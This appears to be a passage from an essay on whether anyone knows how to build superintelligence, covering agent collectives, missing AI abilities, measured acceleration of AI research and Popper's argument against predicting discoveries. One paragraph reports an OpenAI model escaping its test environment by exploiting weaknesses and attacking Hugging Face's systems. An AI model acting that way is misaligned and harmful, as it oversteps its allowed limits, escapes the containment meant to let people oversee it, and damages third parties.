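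The proposed evolutions are fairly concrete. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples that part of the work. In newer designs such as Mamba, the work grows only in proportion to the length. Retrieval systems let a model look things up instead of relying on what it memorised. Researchers are also training world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action, so that an agent can test a plan in simulation before acting. Researchers have published and tested designs for each of these, but how far each would advance AI toward superintelligence remains unknown.

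Genewein and colleagues only speculate about what a true shift might involve. Their examples include artificial neurons that communicate in brief pulses as brain cells do, analogue chips, and training by trial and error from the start. They expect a shift to come when researchers reach the limits of present methods, and they say predicting one is nearly impossible. They add, fairly, that this is no reason to dismiss the pathway. But it makes the pathway a forecast that researchers will find another approach if the current one stops working, with no instructions for building anything. The pathway reaches only the lowest degree of specification, "known to be possible", and the evidence for that possibility is that brains learn in ways current models don't.

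Alexander Lerchner, one of their co-authors, argues that a shift might be needed because current models learn from concepts that people have already put into words, and so may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model trained on as much text as today, but all of it written before Newton, would reason its way to general relativity with no calculus or theory of gravitation to start from. If superintelligence requires such new concepts, an AI would have to discover them by observing and experimenting, and thinking faster would not speed up the chemical reactions or the growth of organisms it needed to study.

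The comparison is a little unfair to the model. A brilliant person with the same library would not have reached general relativity either, and it took many people more than two centuries after Newton. The thought experiment may therefore show only that one mind can't do the work of a civilisation. In 2026, AI systems proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing and found faster ways to multiply matrices, so they can get beyond what people know. These results don't settle whether a model could come up with a theory like general relativity, because people had already posed both questions in existing terms.

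### Collectives of many agents

Genewein and colleagues argue that many AGI agents might together form a superintelligence by dividing problems into parts, specialising and combining the results, much as a company can design and manufacture an airliner when no individual could. Such a collective could have a central planner, as a company does, or it could resemble a market in which agents bid for tasks and prices direct their effort. Agents would also have some advantages over human staff, because they can be exact copies of one another with the same goals, and an AI chief executive could talk to every employee.

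Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI itself may also arrive as a society of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model. They point out that the major transitions in the history of life, such as the one from single cells to many-celled organisms, were highly social. If they are right, the route might not require first building a single model that matches a person at everything.

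Simple versions already exist in biomedical research, where teams of agents run tournaments between proposed new uses for existing drugs. Researchers have also begun to look for scaling laws for groups, measuring how the speed and cost of a job change as agents join it. These changes depend on how well the job can be divided. If 95% of a project can be shared among any number of agents and the other 5% has to happen in order, a thousand agents would finish it about 20 times faster than one agent, and a million would be barely faster than a thousand.

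A team of agents can also be faster than a single agent without being more capable. Human groups outdo their members partly because the members know different things. Agents in current teams are often one model with different instructions, and Genewein and colleagues say that the gains from such teams often come from working in parallel rather than from specialising. They consider it an open research question whether near-identical agents can be more capable together than apart, and how to keep a false but persuasive idea from spreading through the whole group.

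This pathway is hard to place on the scale because some parts are described much more fully than others. Developers have a tested recipe for making a team of agents that writes software. They could then use a search procedure to look for a superintelligent organisation, repeatedly varying the number of agents, their roles and their rules and keeping whatever works. An engineering plan would specify the organisation, but Genewein and colleagues describe a company, a market and a collective of copies without saying which would work. They note that researchers poorly understand how abilities emerge in such systems. They also assume that the agents are AGIs, which someone would still have to build.

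### Who has said they know how

Senior people at OpenAI have disagreed about whether anyone knows how to build these systems. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, reports that Altman wrote in January 2025 that he was confident OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Within weeks Noam Brown, a leading researcher there, wrote that there were good reasons for optimism but that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain".

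The two statements are compatible if Altman meant that OpenAI had a promising search procedure and Brown meant that it had no complete plan. Altman did not publish a method that would let anyone check his claim. Nearly two years later, OpenAI has not announced an AGI, which counts somewhat against his statement, though a company can know how to build something and still need years to build it.

In his latest remarks, Altman is more confident about where AI is heading but less sure about what will happen along the way. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also said it was hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people will be able to do, or how quickly.

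Sutskever has moved in the other direction. In his November 2025 interview he spoke of "systems that don't exist, that we don't know how to build", and said that the field had returned to an age of research. By July 2026 he was saying publicly that Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company he founded after leaving OpenAI, had research worth scaling up, and that a large computer from the chipmaker Nvidia would make this possible. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports the remark and a $5 billion investment by Nvidia. Sutskever believes that enlarging current models brings diminishing returns, and wants a way of learning closer to the brain's. If both statements are sincere, he went in eight months from not knowing how to build such systems to having at least a part that he thought worth building at scale.

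Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that larger language models will not reach human-level intelligence and that conceptual breakthroughs are still needed. He is one of the few sceptics to have proposed a design. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a system with separate modules for perceiving, predicting the consequences of actions, judging those consequences, remembering and choosing what to do. Another module would set the others up for each task. LeCun came closer than most to an engineering plan, but he left open how this last module could learn to break a complex task into manageable subgoals, a problem he acknowledged nobody had solved. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that works on world models.

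In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents doubted that current approaches would scale to AGI. Those approaches have changed since. Reinforcement learning and other training after the initial text prediction now often use as much computing as the prediction stage, or more, according to Genewein and colleagues, who agree that simply enlarging a text predictor will not produce AGI. Most respondents could be right even if developers reach AGI soon by adding to what they have. The dispute is now about whether the remaining additions are of the kind that researchers already make every year, or whether one of them is a breakthrough that could take decades.

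### The abilities that sceptics call missing

A list of missing abilities is a more useful guide than general confidence or doubt, because each item can be checked. The missing abilities sceptics name most often are continual learning, data efficiency, hierarchical planning and reliability.

People get better at a new job month after month, but an LLM's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it loses whatever it picks up during a task unless it keeps a record. Developers can adjust the weights as the model works, but new material tends to overwrite old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. They get around this by letting models take notes, search documents and reread their earlier work, and with such help agents can now pursue a research project for a week. Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning among the clear limitations of today's models. SSI hopes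 to fill this gap, among others. In August, גלעד (2026) described the company's unreleased product in the Israeli newspaper Globes (*השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*) as a way to overcome models' memory limits and let them adapt to each user in real time.

Data efficiency is the ability to learn much from little. By the early teens a child has encountered about 100 million words, while developers train LLMs on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. Sutskever thinks the underlying weakness is poor generalisation, since a model that excels at one task can fail when the setting changes. The mathematical successes of 2026 don't show that developers have fixed this, because software can generate and check as much practice in mathematics as anyone will pay for. Superintelligence might not require a fix, since a system that became the world's best chemist would still be the best even if it had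 needed ten thousand lifetimes of reading. The weakness matters more in fields where data is scarce and each new observation takes months.

In hierarchical planning, an agent breaks a distant goal into stages and the stages into steps, and revises them as things go wrong. Progress is easier to see here. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated Bun, a program of some 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Work of that length is hard to finish without some kind of plan. But a translation has a fixed goal, and tests can show at each stage whether the new program still behaves like the old one. Agents did less well on the open-ended research in the CRUX test, and Genewein and colleagues still count robust planning among AI's weaknesses.

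Reliability has improved more on tasks where a program can check the answer. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in only 1% of its attempts. If a program can recognise a correct solution, 500 attempts will produce at least one with a probability above 99%, and the user sees only that solution. Without such a program, the user must find the roughly five correct answers among the 500. This largely explains how models can settle famous conjectures and still write research papers that specialists would reject. Genewein and colleagues report that newer models have less of a problem with invented facts and with attacks that hide instructions in a model's input. They add that vulnerability to such attacks may be unavoidable in systems trained to predict text.

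Unlike a reliable employee, an agent can also be very good at finishing a task but bad at staying within its instructions. 余 describes how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July 2026 by finding weaknesses in it, and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

As of December 2026, developers have made substantial progress on planning and reliability wherever software can check the work. They have found partial substitutes for continual learning and have mostly compensated for poor data efficiency by supplying more data. But nobody knows every ability that general intelligence requires, so a model that did well on all four of these might still lack a fifth.

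### Methods that companies keep secret

All of this concerns what people have published, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons not to publish their best ideas. Sutskever withheld his ideas about human-like learning in the 2025 interview. The factor of 3 a year for algorithms rests partly on indirect estimates, because the leading companies do not disclose how efficient their algorithms have become. A few companies may therefore be able to describe a method even if nobody outside them can.

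The Nvidia deal is the best public hint that a company has something valuable it hasn't published. Nvidia received rare access to SSI's confidential research before investing, and presumably liked what it saw. But it also had ordinary business reasons to invest, since SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips and the deal moved it to Nvidia's. And an investor can think an idea is worth $5 billion without believing that it completes the route to superintelligence.

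Outsiders who infer a secret method from insiders' behaviour have been wrong, or at least early. In January 2025 the writer Gwern Branwen suggested that OpenAI might have reached AI that improves itself, citing its staff's sudden optimism. Altman replied to the wider rumours by telling people to cut their expectations a hundredfold. Methods in this field also tend not to stay secret for long. In September 2024 OpenAI first showed a model trained to reason at length, but did not explain how it had trained it. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a comparable model and a description of its training.

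A hidden advance on one of the missing abilities is therefore quite plausible, and SSI may have one. A complete hidden route is much less likely, because it would require solving several problems that thousands of researchers are working on openly, and the people who knew it would have to keep it secret while moving between rival employers.

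## Leaving the method for AI to find

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that people need not find the method themselves. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before the end of the twentieth century.

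Good's argument starts from a machine that is already superintelligent, so it explains how a superintelligence would improve but not how anyone would get one. The version that people defend today starts lower, with AI that is about as good at AI research as the people now doing it. It has three premises:

1. Developers can make AI good enough at AI research.
2. Its research produces AI that is better still at AI research.
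3. The gains do not run out before they reach superintelligence.

If all three hold, AI would later work out how to build superintelligence, so it would matter much less if critics are right that nobody can describe a method now.

### Explaining one unbuilt machine by another

Davies objects that this explains one unbuilt machine by pointing to another. When people ask how engineers will build an intelligent machine, the answer is that an earlier intelligent machine will build it, but nobody has described how to build the earlier one. Newport makes much the same objection in complaining about a sleight of hand.

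The charge is fair against Good's version. Whether it is fair against the modern version depends on how much the first AI researcher would differ from AI that already exists. Computer chips show that this kind of explanation can be sound. Engineers laid out the first microprocessors largely by hand around 1970, and none of them could have described a chip with a hundred billion transistors. They used computers to design better chips, which ran better design software, and after many rounds their successors had such a chip. Someone in 1970 who said that computers would help design it would have been right, and could have pointed to working computers, but would have had little idea whether it would take ten years or fifty.

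One answer to Davies is that developers need to specify only the first step, which is how to get from today's models to one that does AI research well. They wouldn't have to say how a superintelligence would work. They can search for that first step, and they can score at least part of the search by measuring whether a change to a training method reduces the computing needed for a given result.

The answer covers only the first premise. An AI that equalled the best human researchers could get stuck on the same problems they do. If the missing idea depends on years of slow experiments, a million copies of the AI would be waiting for the same results. People who expect AI to find the method therefore also need a reason to think that each round of research makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder.

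Davies also treats the first machine as something that engineers either have or haven't built. But AI can take over research a piece at a time, and progress can speed up long before any AI could do the whole job, so people can look for that speed-up now.

### How much AI already speeds up research

The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving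 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) explains that the estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", which software or a language model can grade.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same kind of data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

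The result also depends on unreleased models. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with a model called Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one could argue this from the public models alone.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. If that share applies to the extra 0.9 in the index, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

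Outsiders can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. There are still some reasons to trust METR. It took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, its team also had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

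Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power and how well people oversee AI agents. On the first measure, Anthropic reported that its model, Claude, led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading the work means doing it with only light human supervision, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). The podcast host Patel (2026) cites Anthropic's figures in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*.

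A 26% share is not enough to double the pace. If Claude's part took no time and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI must also speed up the work that people still lead, and there are signs that it does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality.

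AI cannot yet do the whole job. As METR understands it, AI does not make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So developers have part of the first machine, and how much depends on how important the remaining human contributions are.

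#### What a doubling requires

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have become much more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The first reason is that better algorithms are only one source of growth in effective compute. On the rates in the previous section, training compute grows 3.75-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5) and algorithms add a factor of 3, for a total of 11.25. Doubling the pace means getting two years' growth in one:

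$$11.25^2 \approx 127 \approx 3.75 \times 34$$

If computing power still supplies only a factor of 3.75, algorithms have to supply a factor of 34 instead of 3, which is as much as they used to supply in about 3.2 years. Cotra's own assumptions give a slightly lower figure of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second reason is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

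$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing for experiments}}$$

With the same computing power, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra puts the speed-up needed today at perhaps tenfold, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside. That is worth much more than giving each researcher nine colleagues, because colleagues have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure.

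Other estimates of the speed-up needed differ a lot. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working five times as fast would double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take about ten times the gain it was then seeing, or around fortyfold. If Anthropic was right, staff who are twelve times as fast could not have doubled the pace. Either METR's figure is too high, or Anthropic underestimated how much speeding up researchers adds to progress, or the staff are wrong about themselves.

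### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

Patel thinks AI will soon equal the best human AI researchers, and his main evidence is how fast it has improved at mathematics. By his account, models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they solved hardly any high-school competition problems, and in 2025 they earned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps nobody had seriously tried the first ones they solved. Then an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Genewein and colleagues describe that result as a proof of finite-time blowup with forcing, which means the equations allow a smooth flow driven by an outside force to break down after a finite time.

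In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a particular function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. As Herbst recounts in *167 Years, Then a Week* (2026), Anthropic released a proof in theoretical computer science the same month. Since the late 1970s, researchers had seen the problem it addressed as preparation for P versus NP, a much more famous and still unsolved problem that asks whether an easily checked answer is always easy to find.

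AI has produced many more results than these. Patel writes of hundreds of important ones that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had failed to reach for decades. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many with proofs in a form that the program Lean can check.

These results are most relevant to the no-route argument where experts had no promising approach. For Navier–Stokes, they had some promising approaches. In 2014 Terence Tao proved that a modified version of the equations breaks down in this way, and sketched how someone might extend the idea to the real ones. In 2022 Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou announced a computer-assisted proof of breakdown for related equations that leave out friction. The Riemann hypothesis is a better test because mathematicians had no approach that specialists widely expected to succeed,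 though they had restated it in dozens of ways and proved a close analogue in another setting. Anyone who had inferred in 2025 that a proof must be decades away, because nobody could say what it would look like, would have been wrong.

This case differs from superintelligence because the Riemann hypothesis had a precise statement, and people or software can check a proof line by line. Nobody needed to describe the method, since success would be recognisable without it.

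The mathematical results do have one advantage as evidence, since sceptics named them in advance. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that it would be time to panic if AI solved the Millennium Prize problems. He complains that people now say nobody ever doubted AI could do such things, and then name something else it hasn't done yet.

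#### Proving theorems and asking questions

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objects in *Mathematics Is More Than Proof* (2026) that proving is only part of what mathematicians do. He sees "very little evidence" that current AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of enquiry. Many mathematicians agree that their subject is more than proof. Sanderson writes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that they have always used proofs as a stand-in for their real aim, which is human understanding, and that a proof nobody understands is a poor stand-in.

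Patel accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if AI can solve a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, it can achieve a lot without that ability. He also argues that the ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts, and inventing group theory was worth more to them than settling most individual conjectures. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter. It can use a method without understanding it, and the field has needed little new theory over the past fifteen years. So solving one well-defined problem after another would be enormously valuable in AI research.

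Patel also concedes that AI has made more progress on easily checked mathematical work, such as finding counterexamples, than on new theories. But he thinks AI research is mostly easily checked work, in which a persistent researcher who can connect ideas from neighbouring fields will find many easy gains.

Patel uses the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, to show how much well-directed persistence could achieve in AI research. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has argued to him that people could have invented it two years earlier. By then, many researchers had identified attention, in which a network weighs which parts of a text are relevant to one another, as a way to share information across long passages and do more of the training in parallel. On this view, the main ingredients were available, and a tireless system that knew all the literature could have combined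 them sooner.

This is plausible, but hindsight makes the discovery look easier than it was. In 2015 researchers could have combined hundreds of existing ideas, and someone looking back sees only the combination that worked. To judge how well an AI would have done, we would need to know how many equally promising combinations it would have tried first, and how much time and computing each would have taken. Two years is also a modest gain. If people usually find such ideas within two years of when they become available, an AI that searches faster can save at most two years on each, unless it also speeds up the work that makes the next idea available.

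The comparison with mathematics is weakest on the time and computing power needed to test an idea. A computer can check a proof quickly, whereas testing an idea about training requires training a model. Researchers try ideas on small models first, but some that help a small model do nothing for a large one, and a full-scale test can occupy a large part of a company's chips for months.

Patel's answer to Ord also works better for improving current methods than for replacing them. If superintelligence needs a new paradigm, somebody has to notice that the usual measure of progress is the wrong one, which is much closer to posing a question than to answering one. The CRUX test suggests that agents are still weak at this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has clearly accelerated since models trained to reason at length appeared in 2024, but cautions that it may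 not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

### Whether the gains run out

If AI does become as good at research as the best people, how fast it improves after that depends on whether each improvement makes the next one quicker or slower. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes a year. Ten doublings would take two years if each took half as long as the one before, six and a half years if each took 10% less time, and sixteen years if each took 10% more. The AI would then be about a thousand times better on whatever scale measures its ability, but nobody knows how many doublings superintelligence would need.

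If each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the term "singularity" comes from it. Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They write that in real systems, frictions usually bend the curve into an S shape long before it nears infinity, but that nobody knows when this would happen to automated AI research. The curve will almost certainly bend eventually, but that alone doesn't mean superintelligence is distant, because it could bend after AI has passed the best humans.

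Ramez Naam, a technology writer who foresaw the fall in the price of solar power, thinks AI progress will start to slow early. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In a simple model, a self-sustaining loop turns each gain into a further gain of the same size. A loop five to ten times weaker would turn a 10% improvement into a further 1 or 2%, then a fraction of a percent, and the total gain would level off at between 11 and 12.5%. After that, AI would keep improving only because people kept adding chips, money and staff.

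Naam's strongest reason is that progress keeps getting harder. Developers already need exponentially more resources to maintain a steady pace, so much of AI's help may go into preventing a slowdown. Cotra's calculation includes the same effect, but the two disagree about how large it is relative to AI's help.

Part of Naam's case has since weakened. He wrote in September that he saw no signs of acceleration, and six weeks later METR reported a doubling at Anthropic. He had said that he could be wrong and that the question needed better data. But a doubling over one year is compatible with both views. The test scores so far would look much the same whether AI tools had moved Anthropic once to a higher but steady pace or the acceleration was beginning to compound.

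On 28 September, the day after Naam's essay appeared, more than twenty researchers warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and compress years of progress into months or less. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. All wrote in a personal capacity. Stan reports that they cited tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They wanted governments to prepare, because "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins.

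Their strongest reason is the number of researchers AI would add. It takes decades to raise and train a human expert, but a company with an AI as good as one can run as many copies as its chips allow. The group estimates that a single developer could have the equivalent of millions of top researchers. No earlier invention increased the number of inventors so suddenly, so past rates of progress may be a poor guide to future ones.

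How much those millions would achieve depends on how much they need experiments. In Cotra's model, a millionfold increase in labour with no extra computing power would make discovery a thousand times faster. The model assumes that thought can always make up for missing experiments. If it can't, the researchers would soon have ideas they couldn't test, and the pace would depend on the supply of chips. Running the copies would also use chips, leaving fewer for experiments.

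Milder bottlenecks have already appeared. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, the time people needed to review it became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. People can remove some constraints as they arise, for instance by having AI do more of the reviewing, but a new chip factory takes more than a year to build.

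The clearest way to decide between Naam and Cotra would be to see whether the pace at Anthropic and its rivals keeps rising, but that may be difficult. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown centre that Toner directs, concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect in advance or to rule out. Nearly all the useful evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

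## Whether a discovery can be predicted before it is made

If superintelligence depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, anyone who predicts when it will arrive is predicting a discovery. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can do this scientifically. His argument is a problem for people who expect superintelligence within five years, but also for the second premise of the no-route argument, because someone who says the missing idea is decades away is predicting a discovery too.

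### Popper's argument

Popper's target was what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which a scholar can work out what kind of society comes next. Marx, who held that capitalism must give way to socialism, was one of his main examples. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper offered a refutation in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
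2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that makes predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism fails in its basic aim.

Only the first two steps are premises, and the first is hard to dispute. *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates it with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would soon make mass starvation inevitable. Malthus could not take account of what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births, and his prediction failed.

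The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Popper supports it informally by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not a future discovery. Popper admitted that his informal argument was not a logical proof, and he published one in *The Open Universe* (1982). There he argued that no scientist or computer can predict its own future results by scientific methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that a whole society can't scientifically predict its own future knowledge either.

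Popper's argument allows for some kinds of prediction. He accepted conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow", which economists make all the time. He also accepted that astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally, because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, while human history is neither. He warned against mistaking a trend for a law, since a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. The growth in effective compute is such a trend, and a forecaster who extends it is assuming that money and new algorithms will keep coming.

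### Predicting the wheel

In chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre develops an example that he credits to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. He describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict an invention that consists of a radically new concept, since stating the prediction requires the concept.

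MacIntyre uses the word "radically" to answer the objection that people seem to have predicted a new invention when they imagined flying machines long before anyone built one. He replies that anyone who knows what birds and machines are can combine the two ideas, so a flying machine is new but not radically new. He adds that his argument concerns predictions with rational grounds, whereas writers such as Jules Verne only foretold inventions.

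The Stone Age speaker couldn't predict the wheel without describing it, but he could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones within ten years. He would then be describing what the invention will do without saying how it will work, and he would need only ideas he already has.

A forecast of superintelligence is of this second kind. The prediction is that a machine will outdo the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and people already know what most of those tasks are and roughly what doing them better would look like. The forecast doesn't include an account of how the machine will work, which may depend on concepts that nobody has yet. Anyone who could give that account in full would already have made the discovery.

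Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the real example of television, which people at the start of the twentieth century predicted without understanding how to make a set. Its main objection to Popper is more basic, that his second premise is true only because of how he defines future knowledge. If the term means whatever people will know later and don't know now, then of course nobody knows it now. Similarly, a professor could tell a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article still concludes that unforeseen knowledge will probably shape history, because it always has. This is sensible, but it is based on experience, not logic.

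MacIntyre also argues from mathematics. In 1936 Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in a sufficiently rich system of logic, whether the statement has a proof. MacIntyre infers that no computer program could pick out statements that are unproved today but will have proofs within ten years, and that the future of mathematics is therefore unpredictable.

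Church's theorem rules out a procedure that correctly determines whether any given statement can be proved, but forecasting a discovery doesn't require one. A forecaster can look at how many people are working on a conjecture and how much progress they have made lately, and give a 70% chance that someone will prove it by 2036. She is well calibrated if about seven in ten of her 70% forecasts come true.

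MacIntyre's demand for rational grounds is harder to meet, though it is fairly easy to find grounds for thinking that something can be done. Birds were a reason to think that flight was possible, and brains are a reason to think that machine intelligence is. But the Stone Age speaker had no grounds for saying ten years rather than ten thousand. He would have needed to know roughly how hard the invention was to find, which depends on what the invention is. Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments are therefore much stronger against exact dates than against the prediction that something will eventually exist.

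### Late dates are predictions too

Suppose that superintelligence needs one new idea. Someone who says it will arrive by 2029 is claiming that researchers will have found the idea and made it work by then. To say that it certainly won't arrive before 2060 is also to make a claim about future knowledge, namely that nobody will have a good enough idea in time to use it before then. That claim is sweeping because it covers every idea anyone might have in the period. If Popper's second premise is true, neither claim has scientific support.

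Popper would agree with Newport and other critics that forecasters cannot justify their dates. But in the earlier terms, his argument supports only the claim that superintelligent AI is "undatable", not that it is "far off".

Popper's argument is a much stronger objection to ruling out superintelligence for the rest of the century than for the next month. Little new knowledge accumulates in a month, so a person who denies that superintelligence will arrive by January hardly needs to predict any discoveries, while denying that it will arrive this century means predicting that more than seventy years of new ideas won't lead to it.

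Some forecasts don't depend on when a discovery will be made. Brooks expects decades of development, which would delay superintelligence even if somebody had the missing idea tomorrow. A person who thinks present methods need only more chips isn't predicting a discovery either. Most forecasts based on scaling also count on better algorithms, so they still depend partly on discoveries.

A forecaster can also give a probability, such as a 20% chance of superintelligence per decade, without claiming to know what anyone will discover. MacIntyre himself accepts that scholars can explain how often some types of discovery occur in a given period, though nobody could have predicted any particular one. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down in a year without knowing which ones. The comparison is only partial, because insurers have records of millions of houses, while superintelligence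 would be the first of its kind.

### Designing a machine before anyone can build it

Sometimes people can say more about a future technology than what it would do. Exploratory engineering uses known physics to show that a technology is possible before anyone can build it. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler named and promoted the method. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains that an exploratory design leads only to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce, whereas an ordinary engineering design leads to a product.

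Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler on the example of spaceflight. Engineers in the early twentieth century lacked the expertise and metalworking techniques to build large aerospace vehicles, but they understood the physics of rockets well and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures with reasonable accuracy. Those who studied the matter were therefore confident that rockets could reach orbit.

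Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the central calculation in 1903:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

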